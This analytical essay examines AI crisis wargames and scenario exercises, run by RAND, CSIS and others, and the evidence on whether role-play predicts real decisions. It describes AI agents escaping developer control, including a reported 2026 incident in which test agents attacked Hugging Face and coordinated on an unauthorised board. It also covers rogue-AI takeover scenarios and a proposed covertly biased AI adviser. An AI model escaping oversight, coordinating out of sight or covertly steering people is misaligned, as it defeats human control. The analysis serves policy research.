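### Testing an adviser inside a game

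The easiest way to improve on this would be to put a real AI adviser into a scenario exercise. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that already puts people and AI agents in the same game.

RAND's fixed crises would suit such a test because every group faces nearly the same decision. Each player could consult an AI adviser and then privately record a recommendation before the discussion starts. A randomly chosen half of the players would get an adviser with hidden instructions to favour giving an AI system more authority. The organisers would tell all players beforehand that the advice might be biased, and explain the full design afterwards.

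Suppose half of the players with a neutral adviser recommend giving the AI more authority, and 60% of those with a biased one do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the organisers would need about 385 players in each group. With 13 players to a session, the two groups would fill about 60 sessions, which is realistic for RAND.

A test like this would still last only an afternoon, and players who can't lose their jobs may take advice more casually than real officials do. But it would show whether the adviser actually persuaded anyone in the room. Organisers could also ask the players to revise the adviser's rules at the end of the session and compare what the two groups wrote.

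## What do players decide in cyber, biological and AI race crises?

In a crisis involving AI, players usually have to judge what the AI can do and who controls it before they can agree on a response. When they disagree about what to do, they often turn out to disagree about the facts. For example, players who think China has used AI to attack Los Angeles want to stop China from moving on Taiwan, while players who think an AI attacked on its own want China's help.

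### A cyberattack with no known attacker

The attack on Los Angeles comes from RAND's scenario about an unexplained cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 participants in total. Players first hear that other countries are suffering similar attacks, but nobody tells them who is responsible.

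Every group argued about who was behind the attack. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the US would have to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. The US could hardly prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so players badly wanted a faster way to trace the attack.

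Some invented numbers illustrate how much the harm from waiting matters. Suppose mobilising against China does 10 points of harm if China is innocent, cooperating with China does 6 if China is guilty, and waiting for better evidence does 2 either way. If p is the probability that China did it, mobilising has an expected harm of 10(1 − p) and cooperating has an expected harm of 6p. Waiting is best when both exceed 2, which means p is between 33% and 80%. But if more attacks may come in the meantime, waiting might do 4 points of harm. Then it is never the best choice, and the president should mobilise if p is above 62.5% and cooperate if it is below.

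The players reacted in a similar way. They said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones.

Players also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but that seems too generous, because isolating a clean data centre could still cut off a payment system. The players didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, and asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy.

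In the second turn, players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world. The AI didn't communicate, so players had to guess its goals. Their ideas for fighting it ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. At least some players in every run argued that the US would need AI for its own defence. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others thought vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed for its recovery.

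Players in all four runs thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital by this point, and that a back channel for discussing rogue AI should exist before a crisis. This is sensible, but the scenario makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality, because the Americans learn for certain that an AI was responsible. China would have to take their word for it, and might well suspect an American cyberweapon that had got out of control.

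### A government that paid for the dangerous model

In the three European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, the officials knew that the attackers were using FlowGPT, which belonged to a company their own government had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it, and damaging a strategic asset.

Players spent a lot of time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or just larger versions of the incidents their agencies handle every week. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on thresholds for a national crisis. A threshold such as "ten hospitals offline at once" would have saved them time, though it could also give officials an excuse not to act when nine hospitals are offline.

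Players had no trustworthy way to find out how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on risk assessments that the developer volunteered and had reason to soften. They wanted governments to have technical staff who could test models independently. They also saw public funding and procurement as a way to make developers share more information. This may be the easiest lesson to apply from any of these exercises, because a government that pays for a model can include the right to test it in the contract, before anyone misuses it.

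Players debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. Sharing it broadly would help more potential victims defend themselves, but it might show the attackers what investigators knew. Players had less doubt about what to tell people at home, and found specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

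### Defending against a known enemy

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government and could identify their attacker as China, which was played by an AI agent. CSIS had trained the agent, also called Red Kraken, on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

The game was set during a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were parts of the transport system, such as ports and railways. The other five involved newer weaknesses, such as AI-enabled logistics software and prompt injection (hiding instructions in a text so that an AI system follows them). A side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent.

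The lawmakers spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second move, it attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers, carriers and the military. In the third, it tried to corrupt the data of undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that China could use such attacks to slow an American mobilisation without doing much permanent damage.

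The lawmakers would probably have lost something even to a mediocre opponent. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the US put three on each of the ten targets. An attacker who could see this would need six tokens to win a target, and so could win five. If the US instead concentrated its tokens on fewer targets, the attacker could take each undefended one with only three. Players can learn a useful lesson about setting priorities from the game, but much of that lesson comes from the scoring.

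CSIS also thinks the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, citing the resemblance between Red Kraken's attacks and real Chinese operations. But the agent had learned from records of those operations, so some resemblance was almost guaranteed. The evidence would be stronger if the agent could predict an operation that was missing from its training data.

### A virus made with AI

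In a biological crisis exercise, AI may have played its part before the game begins. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create. The virus causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and experts.

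The scenario establishes that AI can help make a dangerous virus. Players still disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

These two disagreements are probably connected. In an invented example, 20 groups already have the skills to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. If AI doubles that chance to 2%, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and intelligence agencies can concentrate on watching the same 20 groups. But if AI lets 10,000 more people try, each with a 0.01% chance, it adds one expected success a year. No agency can watch all of those people closely, so restricting the models looks much more attractive. The example shows why two officials could read the same briefing and want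 different policies.

Restricting models works less well once a capable one is freely available, as the European officials found in their second turn. Players also discussed thresholds for deterrence and escalation, but deterrence has limited use against accidents, because a laboratory doesn't weigh the punishment for releasing a virus it doesn't intend to release.

Players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which make sense on either view of AI and would also help in a natural outbreak. They also wanted to monitor the spread of these weapons and strengthen intelligence work. Better equipment would do less to resolve another tension, between security and scientific and commercial progress, because the tools that help design a virus may also help design a vaccine.

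The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) also held an exercise on AI and biology, at the Munich Security Conference, with senior figures from government, industry, universities and think tanks. NTI argues that the Biological Weapons Convention is too slow to deal with AI and lacks the necessary capabilities.

### The race to AGI

Players in an AI race scenario have to judge an AI that may not exist yet. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. In it, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that represents AGI and asks the government for support.

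Players had reason to doubt both claims. Even if American spies were right about what the party had decided, the party could be wrong about how quickly it could succeed. The American company wanted help, so it had an incentive to exaggerate. Players concluded that the government had to be able to judge such technical claims, and Girven lists credible verification among the needs that came up across the six runs.

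Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Sharing that data could be a serious mistake if the company's claim turned out to be false, because a government can restore regulations later but can't easily remove data from a model that has already trained on it.

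Players split mainly over whether to race China or make a deal with it. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were willing to bypass normal government procedures.

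They also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was. An official who imagines a very good remote worker may think there are months to negotiate, while one who imagines a system that can rapidly improve itself may think there are days. The company had announced "AGI", and a more precise claim, such as which jobs the system could do without supervision, might have settled part of the disagreement.

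In Intelligence Rising, players act out an AI race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe almost 200 hours of play in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games outside conferences had 8 to 12 participants. Players came from organizations including universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, and they knew more about AI than most people. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

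Players made their AI more capable by advancing two lines of research, one on language and models of the world and the other on systems that learn by acting in complex environments. At the most advanced level, they reached AGI or something comparable. Players often made international agreements and then struggled to keep them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that racing makes the world less stable, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that even AI well short of AGI can be very disruptive.

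In the game in which China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, for example, the agreement that Alphabet broke had taken six years of game time to negotiate. Companies that no player controlled hadn't signed it, and they continued the research it was meant to stop. China's player had omitted a no-hacking promise from the final draft, and the US team signed in a hurry without noticing. When China came close to winning through cyber power, the US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyberweapons.

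Alphabet tried to build AGI instead. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be the company that had done the most safety research. The US team realised too late to respond that turn, because it had already used both of its actions. More people would have read a real treaty, and a real government could have called the company the same afternoon. But every player had an understandable reason for weakening the agreement, and that could easily happen outside a game too.

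The general conclusions are less well documented than the total of 43 games suggests. Three facilitators, all of whom had helped design the game, each listed what they had learned and then grouped their answers together. They had filled in a form describing the events for only 17 of the games, and they had been discussing the games with each other for years. A facilitator who already believes that races are dangerous may more readily remember the games that ended badly.

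The game was also designed so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is no surprise that companies outpaced governments in most games. It is more informative that governments rarely prevented this, although the rules allowed them to. They mostly reacted to events, and even when they planned ahead, they often didn't plan far enough. With only two actions a turn, players might have found it hard to do much better.

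### AI companies prepare for the backlash

The companies' own rehearsals begin after an imagined disaster. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, executives expect something like a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assume Democrats will move quickly to shut down AI after the midterms.

They also expect a fight over blame. A company would care a lot whether its own agents had escaped from an internal test or a criminal had misused a public model, because in the second case it could at least blame someone else.

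Curi reports that much of the planning is an effort to educate members of Congress. Executives don't think regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. Preparing for a crisis is legitimate, and companies know things that Congress needs to know. But the European officials struggled because their information about the danger came from the developer. If Congress learns about AI mainly from the companies before a disaster, it may have the same problem afterwards.

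Many people in the industry told Curi that they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) thinks this prediction repeats a script that American cyber policy has followed for 30 years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. Lawson also objects that news media treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

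Lawson is right that rehearsing for an event is no evidence that it will happen. People hold fire drills in buildings that never burn. But the executives who expect the event may have seen failures inside their companies that outsiders haven't. If so, those failures are the evidence, and the companies could publish them.

### How players decide what to believe

Players seem to accept what the briefing tells them but question claims made by characters in the scenario. Smith and colleagues identify seven key issues that players wanted to resolve in the cyberattack scenario, but none is whether AI agents could really spread across the world's networks in a week. Many players thought such an AI might be nearly impossible to stop, but they were responding to the amount of spread that RAND had written into the scenario. In Two Moonshots, the claims came from a company and a foreign government,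 and players immediately wondered whether those claims were true.

An exercise can therefore show how officials assess AI only if it leaves questions about the AI unanswered. RAND could rewrite the second turn of the cyberattack scenario so that one American company says an AI is responsible, another disagrees, and China denies everything. The players would then have to decide what evidence would convince them, as a real National Security Council would.

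Judging a rival is harder, because the rival hides what it can do. In Intelligence Rising, China's player saw that Alphabet was openly researching AGI, and attacked. The player thought afterwards that real governments wouldn't find it so obvious what the company was building. Even Alphabet's player misunderstood how close the company was, not realising that another step remained after the research. If the project had been secret, China might have attacked much later or never, or it might have attacked a harmless project by mistake.

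Lawmakers also judge rivals outside games. Defense One's (2026) article about their exercise quotes Representative Michael McCaul as saying that "we know China is three to five months behind us." McCaul had been talking about Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful cyber capabilities. That gap may fairly summarize how Chinese and American models compare, but it's a poor guide to what a Chinese attacker could do, because an attacker can also use or steal American models. Curi mentions a hacker from China who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data from bank customers in South Korea and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it.

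The evidence players ask for depends on what they are unsure about. In the cyberattack scenario, they wanted to capture and study copies of the rogue AI to find out where it came from, who owned it and whether the attack was an accident. They recognised that AI companies employed most of the people who could do this. The European officials wanted independent tests of a model whose maker they already knew.

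None of this would fully establish what an AI intends. Players could learn from a copy of the rogue AI which company trained it, but the company might have lost control of it, sold it or had it stolen. To decide whether to blame China, players would still need ordinary intelligence about who had been running the AI and why.

### Patterns across organisers

Several conclusions recur across the exercises:

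| Pattern | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Governments lack the information or expertise to judge AI | Smith and colleagues, Predd and colleagues, Shamir and colleagues, Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Normal policymaking or diplomacy is too slow | Smith and colleagues, Predd and colleagues, Shamir and colleagues, Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Danger from AI itself is a reason to work with a rival country | Smith and colleagues, Predd and colleagues, Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
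| The right response depends on who launched the attack | Smith and colleagues |
| Protecting a national AI company makes it harder to act | Shamir and colleagues |

The agreement is weaker evidence because the organisers are not all independent. The European exercises had different partners and players but used RAND's format. RAND's notetakers listen for capabilities and plans that players lack, so they will nearly always find some. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) analyses 26 games on economic disruption, which also produced issues, capabilities and playbooks, although the crisis was quite different.

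Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises both make governments look slow. Intelligence Rising's designers built slow governments into the game, and RAND's players have two hours to handle a crisis that gets worse in the second turn. Their agreement that governments are slow is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, coming from different groups using different formats. The finding that governments can't judge AI for themselves is better supported, because players encountered this problem while trying to answer other questions. CSIS, a third organiser, also recommends that intelligence agencies have AI experts in-house or available by phone, though this is its own advice and not a request from the players.

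Short deadlines also lead organisers to urgent conclusions. After a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, the Canadian think tank CIGI recommended in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios, partly because there may be little time. CIGI calls its findings preliminary. An exercise can show that officials would be unprepared if AI advanced quickly, but the reasons to expect such progress have to come from elsewhere.

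Players repeatedly move towards war in some programmes but not in others. Intelligence Rising's facilitators found that races were destabilising, and every run of the Sentient Futures game drifted towards war between the US and China. RAND's players can recommend confronting China, but RAND writes the second turn in advance, so they can't start a war that changes it. The lack of wars in RAND's reports therefore doesn't mean that its players were more peaceful.

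Players in the cyberattack scenario focused mainly on who was to blame because RAND hid the attacker's identity. Smith and colleagues suggest that future exercises could let players trace the attack quickly. Better tracing would look like a good investment if those players agreed on a response. But if they knew a rogue AI was responsible and still couldn't agree on whether to trust China, the difficulty of tracing attacks would not be the main obstacle.

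## Does role-play predict what people really decide?

RAND's players wanted to work with China once they learned that a rogue AI had attacked the US. No such crisis has happened, so nobody can check whether a real National Security Council would do the same or refuse to tell China anything. But two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, have tested whether role-players in more ordinary conflicts make the same decisions as the real parties.

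*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. To find out how companies would behave in a newly competitive power market, its executives played the managers of those companies. The result was so far from what the executives believed that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future". A company would have had less reason to tell this story if its role-play had turned out wrong, so Green's experiments are much better evidence.

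### Eight disguised conflicts

One of the conflicts took place in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries were massing troops on their border when Saudi Arabia called them to a meeting. Green changed the names and gave the story to ten groups of students. Each group could end it with Iraq declaring war, Iraq bombing the dam or Syria releasing more water. Nine of the ten groups chose the release of water, which is what Syria actually did.

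Each student was given one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. The group then met in character, usually for up to an hour, and negotiated until it reached a decision. The students then marked the option on a list that matched their decision. If they ran out of time, they marked what they thought would have happened. Other students read the same material and picked the most likely option without role-playing. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, did the same by email.

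The first study covered six conflicts. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one, added three and combined the results:

| Conflict | Blind guess | Students judging | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
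| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over selling its goods there | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Two telephone companies, over a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers of a steel company, over buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
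| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The figures come from 354 forecasts by students who did not role-play, 101 forecasts by game theorists, and from 105 role-plays. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people interested in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. The typical answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play by novices.

A single role-play was still wrong 38% of the time, so someone who ran each conflict once could expect to get about three of the eight wrong. The most common result across all the groups was right for seven of them. The exception was the artists' conflict, in which the government gave in to their demands. Most exercises about AI play a given situation only once or a handful of times, so they miss much of the benefit of repetition.

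Experience made no obvious difference. In the steel case, Green gave some of the leading roles to students who called themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those eight groups matched the real decision, as did five of the nine ordinary groups. Two groups of experienced negotiators and mediators played the nurses' dispute, and neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, though both correctly guessed how the dispute would have ended. These comparisons are far too small to show that expertise is useless, but they don't support the idea that only experts can play the roles.

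Interaction between people seems to matter more. In *Role Thinking*, Green collected 101 forecasts from people who were asked only to imagine how the other parties would see a conflict. In their summary of this research, Avin and colleagues report that both experts and novices did very badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position.

### How well the result holds up

Eight conflicts is a small sample, but role-play beat the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally accurate, role-play would win every time by luck in only one of 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, such studies. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the choice of conflicts could still have favoured role-play.

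Researchers like interesting conflicts, which are often the ones whose outcomes surprised people. A sample of surprising conflicts would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, checked for this bias by separating conflicts that were easy to judge from hard ones. Role-play cut errors by about half in both groups.

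That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the sample may contain too many surprises overall. In the first three conflicts in the table, students who only judged did worse than a blind guess, which suggests that these outcomes were surprising. Without those three, the judges' average rises to 43% and role-play's to 66%. Role-play's lead shrinks from 31 points to 23, which is still large.

Other critics suggested that game theorists might do better on different types of conflict. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that forecasters should still prefer role-play. Green later tested the suggestion with the three new conflicts (the takeover, the pay grade and the water dispute), which resembled problems game theorists had written about. The game theorists improved to 39%, but role-play got 63%. Green saw no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiments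 tested their judgement rather than game theory itself.

The fixed list of answers is a more serious problem. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was compiled after the conflict had ended, so it always included the correct answer and only a few alternatives. The role-players could also see the list while they negotiated. People in a real crisis have no list that is sure to include the outcome.

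Green partly answers this objection. Five raters scored every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast, so a near miss could earn some credit. Role-play averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. Role-play also did better than the students' judgement in the two conflicts whose lists were not written afterwards, by 60% to 13% in the football dispute and 82% to 64% in the nurses' dispute. Hindsight in the lists is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but nobody knows how well the players would have done without a list.

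In the conflict that Green dropped, the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the customers or the regulator. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Armstrong excluded this conflict because it involved no interaction between opposing parties, and he had already argued that role-play works best when there is such interaction. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means these experiments give no reason to prefer role-play to asking good analysts when the only question is what an AI company's board would do by itself.

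All of this evidence also comes from two closely connected researchers. Armstrong had written several of the conflict descriptions and collected many of the forecasts. He told Green that the first paper would be accepted if Green answered the reviewers reasonably, and then published the favourable assessment of it. Armstrong disclosed this and asked for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005 Green still knew of no comparison by anyone else.

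### What a wargame needs to count as an experiment

Green's design gave many groups the same problem, included a comparison group that didn't play, and had a real decision to score against. Exercises about AI usually lack these features, and wargame researchers don't always want them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Bartels's classification of games into four types: those that draw out how experts think a system works, those that look for new options, those that judge players against a standard, and those that change the conditions and compare the decisions that follow. Only the fourth type is much like an experiment, and most of the AI exercises described so far belong to the first two.

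The sample size in such an experiment is the number of games, because players in the same room influence one another. RAND's virus scenario had 119 participants but only ten games. Suppose seven of the ten groups had recommended sharing intelligence with China. If the ten were a random sample of all the groups RAND could have assembled, the share of all those groups that would recommend it could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

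Repeating a game helps less if the players or rulings are all alike. Intelligence Rising recruited its players by word of mouth, and all five of its conference games took place at effective altruism events, where interest in AI risk is unusually high. Its three facilitators also ruled differently on important questions, such as whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an advanced AI was. If games with one facilitator ended in war more often, the cause could be the players or the rulings.

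Students cost little to recruit in large numbers, and in Green's experiments they reproduced decisions by governments and company boards. This is encouraging for negotiations, since most people understand threats, pay and pride, but less so for a decision about whether to disconnect a data centre, where an ignorant player may choose something that no informed official would consider. Even shared knowledge has limits, as Intelligence Rising's facilitators noticed when Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

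RAND could easily add a comparison group by giving its briefing to people who don't play and asking them to predict what a group of officials would recommend. If they predicted the players' recommendations accurately, RAND would have learned little about officials' decisions from the two-hour session that it couldn't have learned from a questionnaire, though the session might still have trained the players well.

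### What carries over to advanced AI

Avin and colleagues take two more conditions for useful role-play from Armstrong, that forecasters expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict. Forecasters can extrapolate small changes from earlier cases. Advanced AI meets both conditions. It also has few close precedents, which weakens one of the main alternatives to role-play, structured comparison with similar past conflicts. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a summary of Green's research, reports that forecasters who used this method were right 45% of the time, but it is hard to see which past cases they would use for a superintelligence.

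But Green's players had an accurate account of the situation. The nurses' negotiators read Green's description of their own dispute and thought it was fair. In an AI exercise the organisers make up the situation, including what the AI can do. Even if the players respond to it exactly as real officials would, they may be a bad guide to what officials will do in the situation they actually face.

Participants in the experiments also knew what kind of people they were playing. A student who has never worked in a hospital can still imagine wanting a pay rise and being angry that doctors got more. Nobody playing a misaligned AI has such familiar feelings to draw on. The experiments therefore give some reason to trust a player's decisions as president, but almost none to trust a player's decisions as the AI.

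Another difference is that Green's students only had to make a decision, not work out whether a missile would hit the dam. In most AI exercises the decisions come in a chain, and each depends on how the facilitator ruled on the last. If players matched each real decision 62% of the time, independently, they would match five in a row only about 9% of the time. So even if role-play works as well for AI as it did for nurses, the full story of a six-turn game is very unlikely to come true.

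RAND's fixed second turn avoids the chain. But its players are all on the American side, so they can only imagine how China would react to an offer, a method that did badly in the research on role thinking. RAND's sessions are better evidence about what American officials would argue over than about whether their plan would work on anyone else. RAND could learn more about China's response by adding a Chinese delegation and letting the two sides negotiate.

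### Predicting the reaction or predicting the AI

Role-play can help predict how officials would react to a given AI, but not whether that AI will exist. Smith and colleagues built their scenario to study how the US might respond, and they say it is unclear how a loss of control over AI would happen.

A forecast of a real event needs both the chance that a crisis happens and the chance of a given response if it does. Suppose repeated exercises convinced everyone that the US would contact China in 80% of crises caused by a rogue AI. If the chance of such a crisis in the next 18 months is 2%, the chance of a crisis followed by a call to China is 1.6%. If the chance of a crisis is 40%, the combined chance is 32%. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from the chance of a crisis, which has to come from evidence about AI and from forecasters whose record can be checked.

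The reaction also depends on exactly what the AI can do. Officials who would call China about an AI that has seized factories might say nothing about one that has broken into a single company. It would be more useful to learn at what point they change their minds, which organisers could do by giving different groups weaker and stronger versions of the same AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of those firms, METR, found that about 700 agents attacked over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents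 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

Someone who had played RAND's cyberattack scenario the year before might well have felt that it had come true. The two do have something in common:

| | RAND's scenario | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | AI agents outside anyone's control | AI agents outside OpenAI's control |
| Target | Vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems | An AI company |
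| Aim | Unknown | Getting past a test of hacking ability |
| Extent | Spread around the world in about a week | About 700 agents over six days |

Whether this counts as a successful prediction depends on which rows are chosen. "AI agents will escape and attack someone else's computers" came true, but "Rogue AI agents will take over factories around the world" did not. RAND wasn't making a forecast, so it never said which of these it should be judged on.

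The date is just as flexible, since supporters and sceptics can quote different parts of the report. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and its report says that play is set 12 to 18 months ahead. July 2026 falls inside that window. But the report's summary of the scenario dates the attack to late 2025 or early 2026, which would make the scenario several months early.

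RAND had also run nine different scenarios by October 2025. If each independently had a 10% chance of loosely resembling some real event in the following year or so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 61%. People would then talk about the one that matched. For much the same reason, the Sentient Futures organisers found their game's extreme events more believable after a real assassination.

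Role-play would deserve no credit for the premise in any case. RAND's writers put rogue agents in the script because people already discussed losing control of AI as a serious risk. The July attack is real evidence that AI agents can escape and work together on a large scale, which should make people take the premise more seriously regardless of who proposed it first.

Memory makes such comparisons worse. Avin and colleagues cite DeWeerd's observation that people accept as history what they would have rejected at once as a prediction. An official who thought the scenario far-fetched in 2025 may now remember finding it plausible.

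Organisers could avoid most of this by having players write down probabilities before they leave. A question such as "Will AI agents break into another organisation's computers without their developer's permission by the end of 2026?" would have had a clear answer. A second set of questions should cover reactions, such as whether the US government would raise such a break-in with China within a month. These would be scored only if the break-in happened, and would then test what the exercise was designed to explore.

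Researchers could also apply Green's method to AI without waiting for a catastrophe. They could disguise a little-known dispute that has already ended, such as a negotiation between an AI company and a ministry over access to a model, and have groups role-play it without knowing the outcome. The Hugging Face attack would be a poor choice because too many players would recognise it.

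## How do the exercise and the wording of questions bias judgement?

Someone who plays an AI 2027 exercise may finish it believing that superintelligence is closer than they previously thought. They may have learned something relevant, such as how hard it is for two governments to agree on a pause. But exercises can also shift people's estimates without giving them any evidence, and so can expert surveys.

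### What an exercise settles before anyone plays

The pace of AI progress in an exercise is a premise, so playing gives almost no evidence about the real pace. Suppose a player arrives thinking there is a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2030. After six turns, they know more about what people might do if it came, but they should still put the chance close to 10%. They could reasonably change their estimate a little if the other players' behaviour convinced them that no government would slow AI down.

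An exercise's starting date limits the options players can try. The original AI 2027 exercise opens after China has stolen the leading American model, so players cannot test whether better security would have prevented the theft. If they conclude that only emergency powers work, that may be because the exercise started too late for slower measures.

Players also choose whether to attend. Suppose one in ten AI researchers is very worried about a takeover, and 60% of the worried ones accept an invitation to an exercise about it, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 40% of the people in the room are very worried, four times their share of the field. A show of hands at the end would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

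Surveys can have the same problem. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience). The median estimate was a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, but they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

Many of their questions also worked like a scenario exercise, because respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median estimates suggested that digital minds could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. But the same experts gave only a 40% chance that any digital mind would exist by 2040. A headline that gave the billion figure without the assumption would present a conditional estimate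 as a forecast.

The organisers' own views also affect how they rule on players' actions. Running more sessions doesn't fix this. Chance differences between groups average out over 30 runs, but a fast timetable, worried players and a worried facilitator bias the results in the same direction every time. Organisers who expected AI to spread slowly through the economy would have the opposite bias, and their exercise might leave players too relaxed about the risk.

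### Why a detailed story seems likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future with both events also includes the break in relations. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

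Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people thought a result was more likely if they had imagined it. A scenario exercise might strengthen this effect, because players spend hours imagining events together, or weaken it, because they hear one another's objections.

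Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is a good way to check how likely the whole story is. A story might have six steps: AI automates programming, China steals a model, the race speeds up, the leading company misses signs of misalignment, a committee votes to carry on, and the AI takes control. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. A player who finds every step quite likely may feel that the whole story is quite likely too, even though it will probably not happen. If each step had a 90% chance, the whole story would have a 53% chance.

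This arithmetic can also lead people to underestimate the chance of a takeover. The 26% is the chance of one story, and an AI might take control without China having stolen anything. Someone who splits a takeover into 20 steps and gives each an 80% chance will get about 1%, which mostly reflects how many steps they wrote down. To estimate the chance of a takeover, they would have to add up the chances of all the routes to it, including those nobody has thought of.

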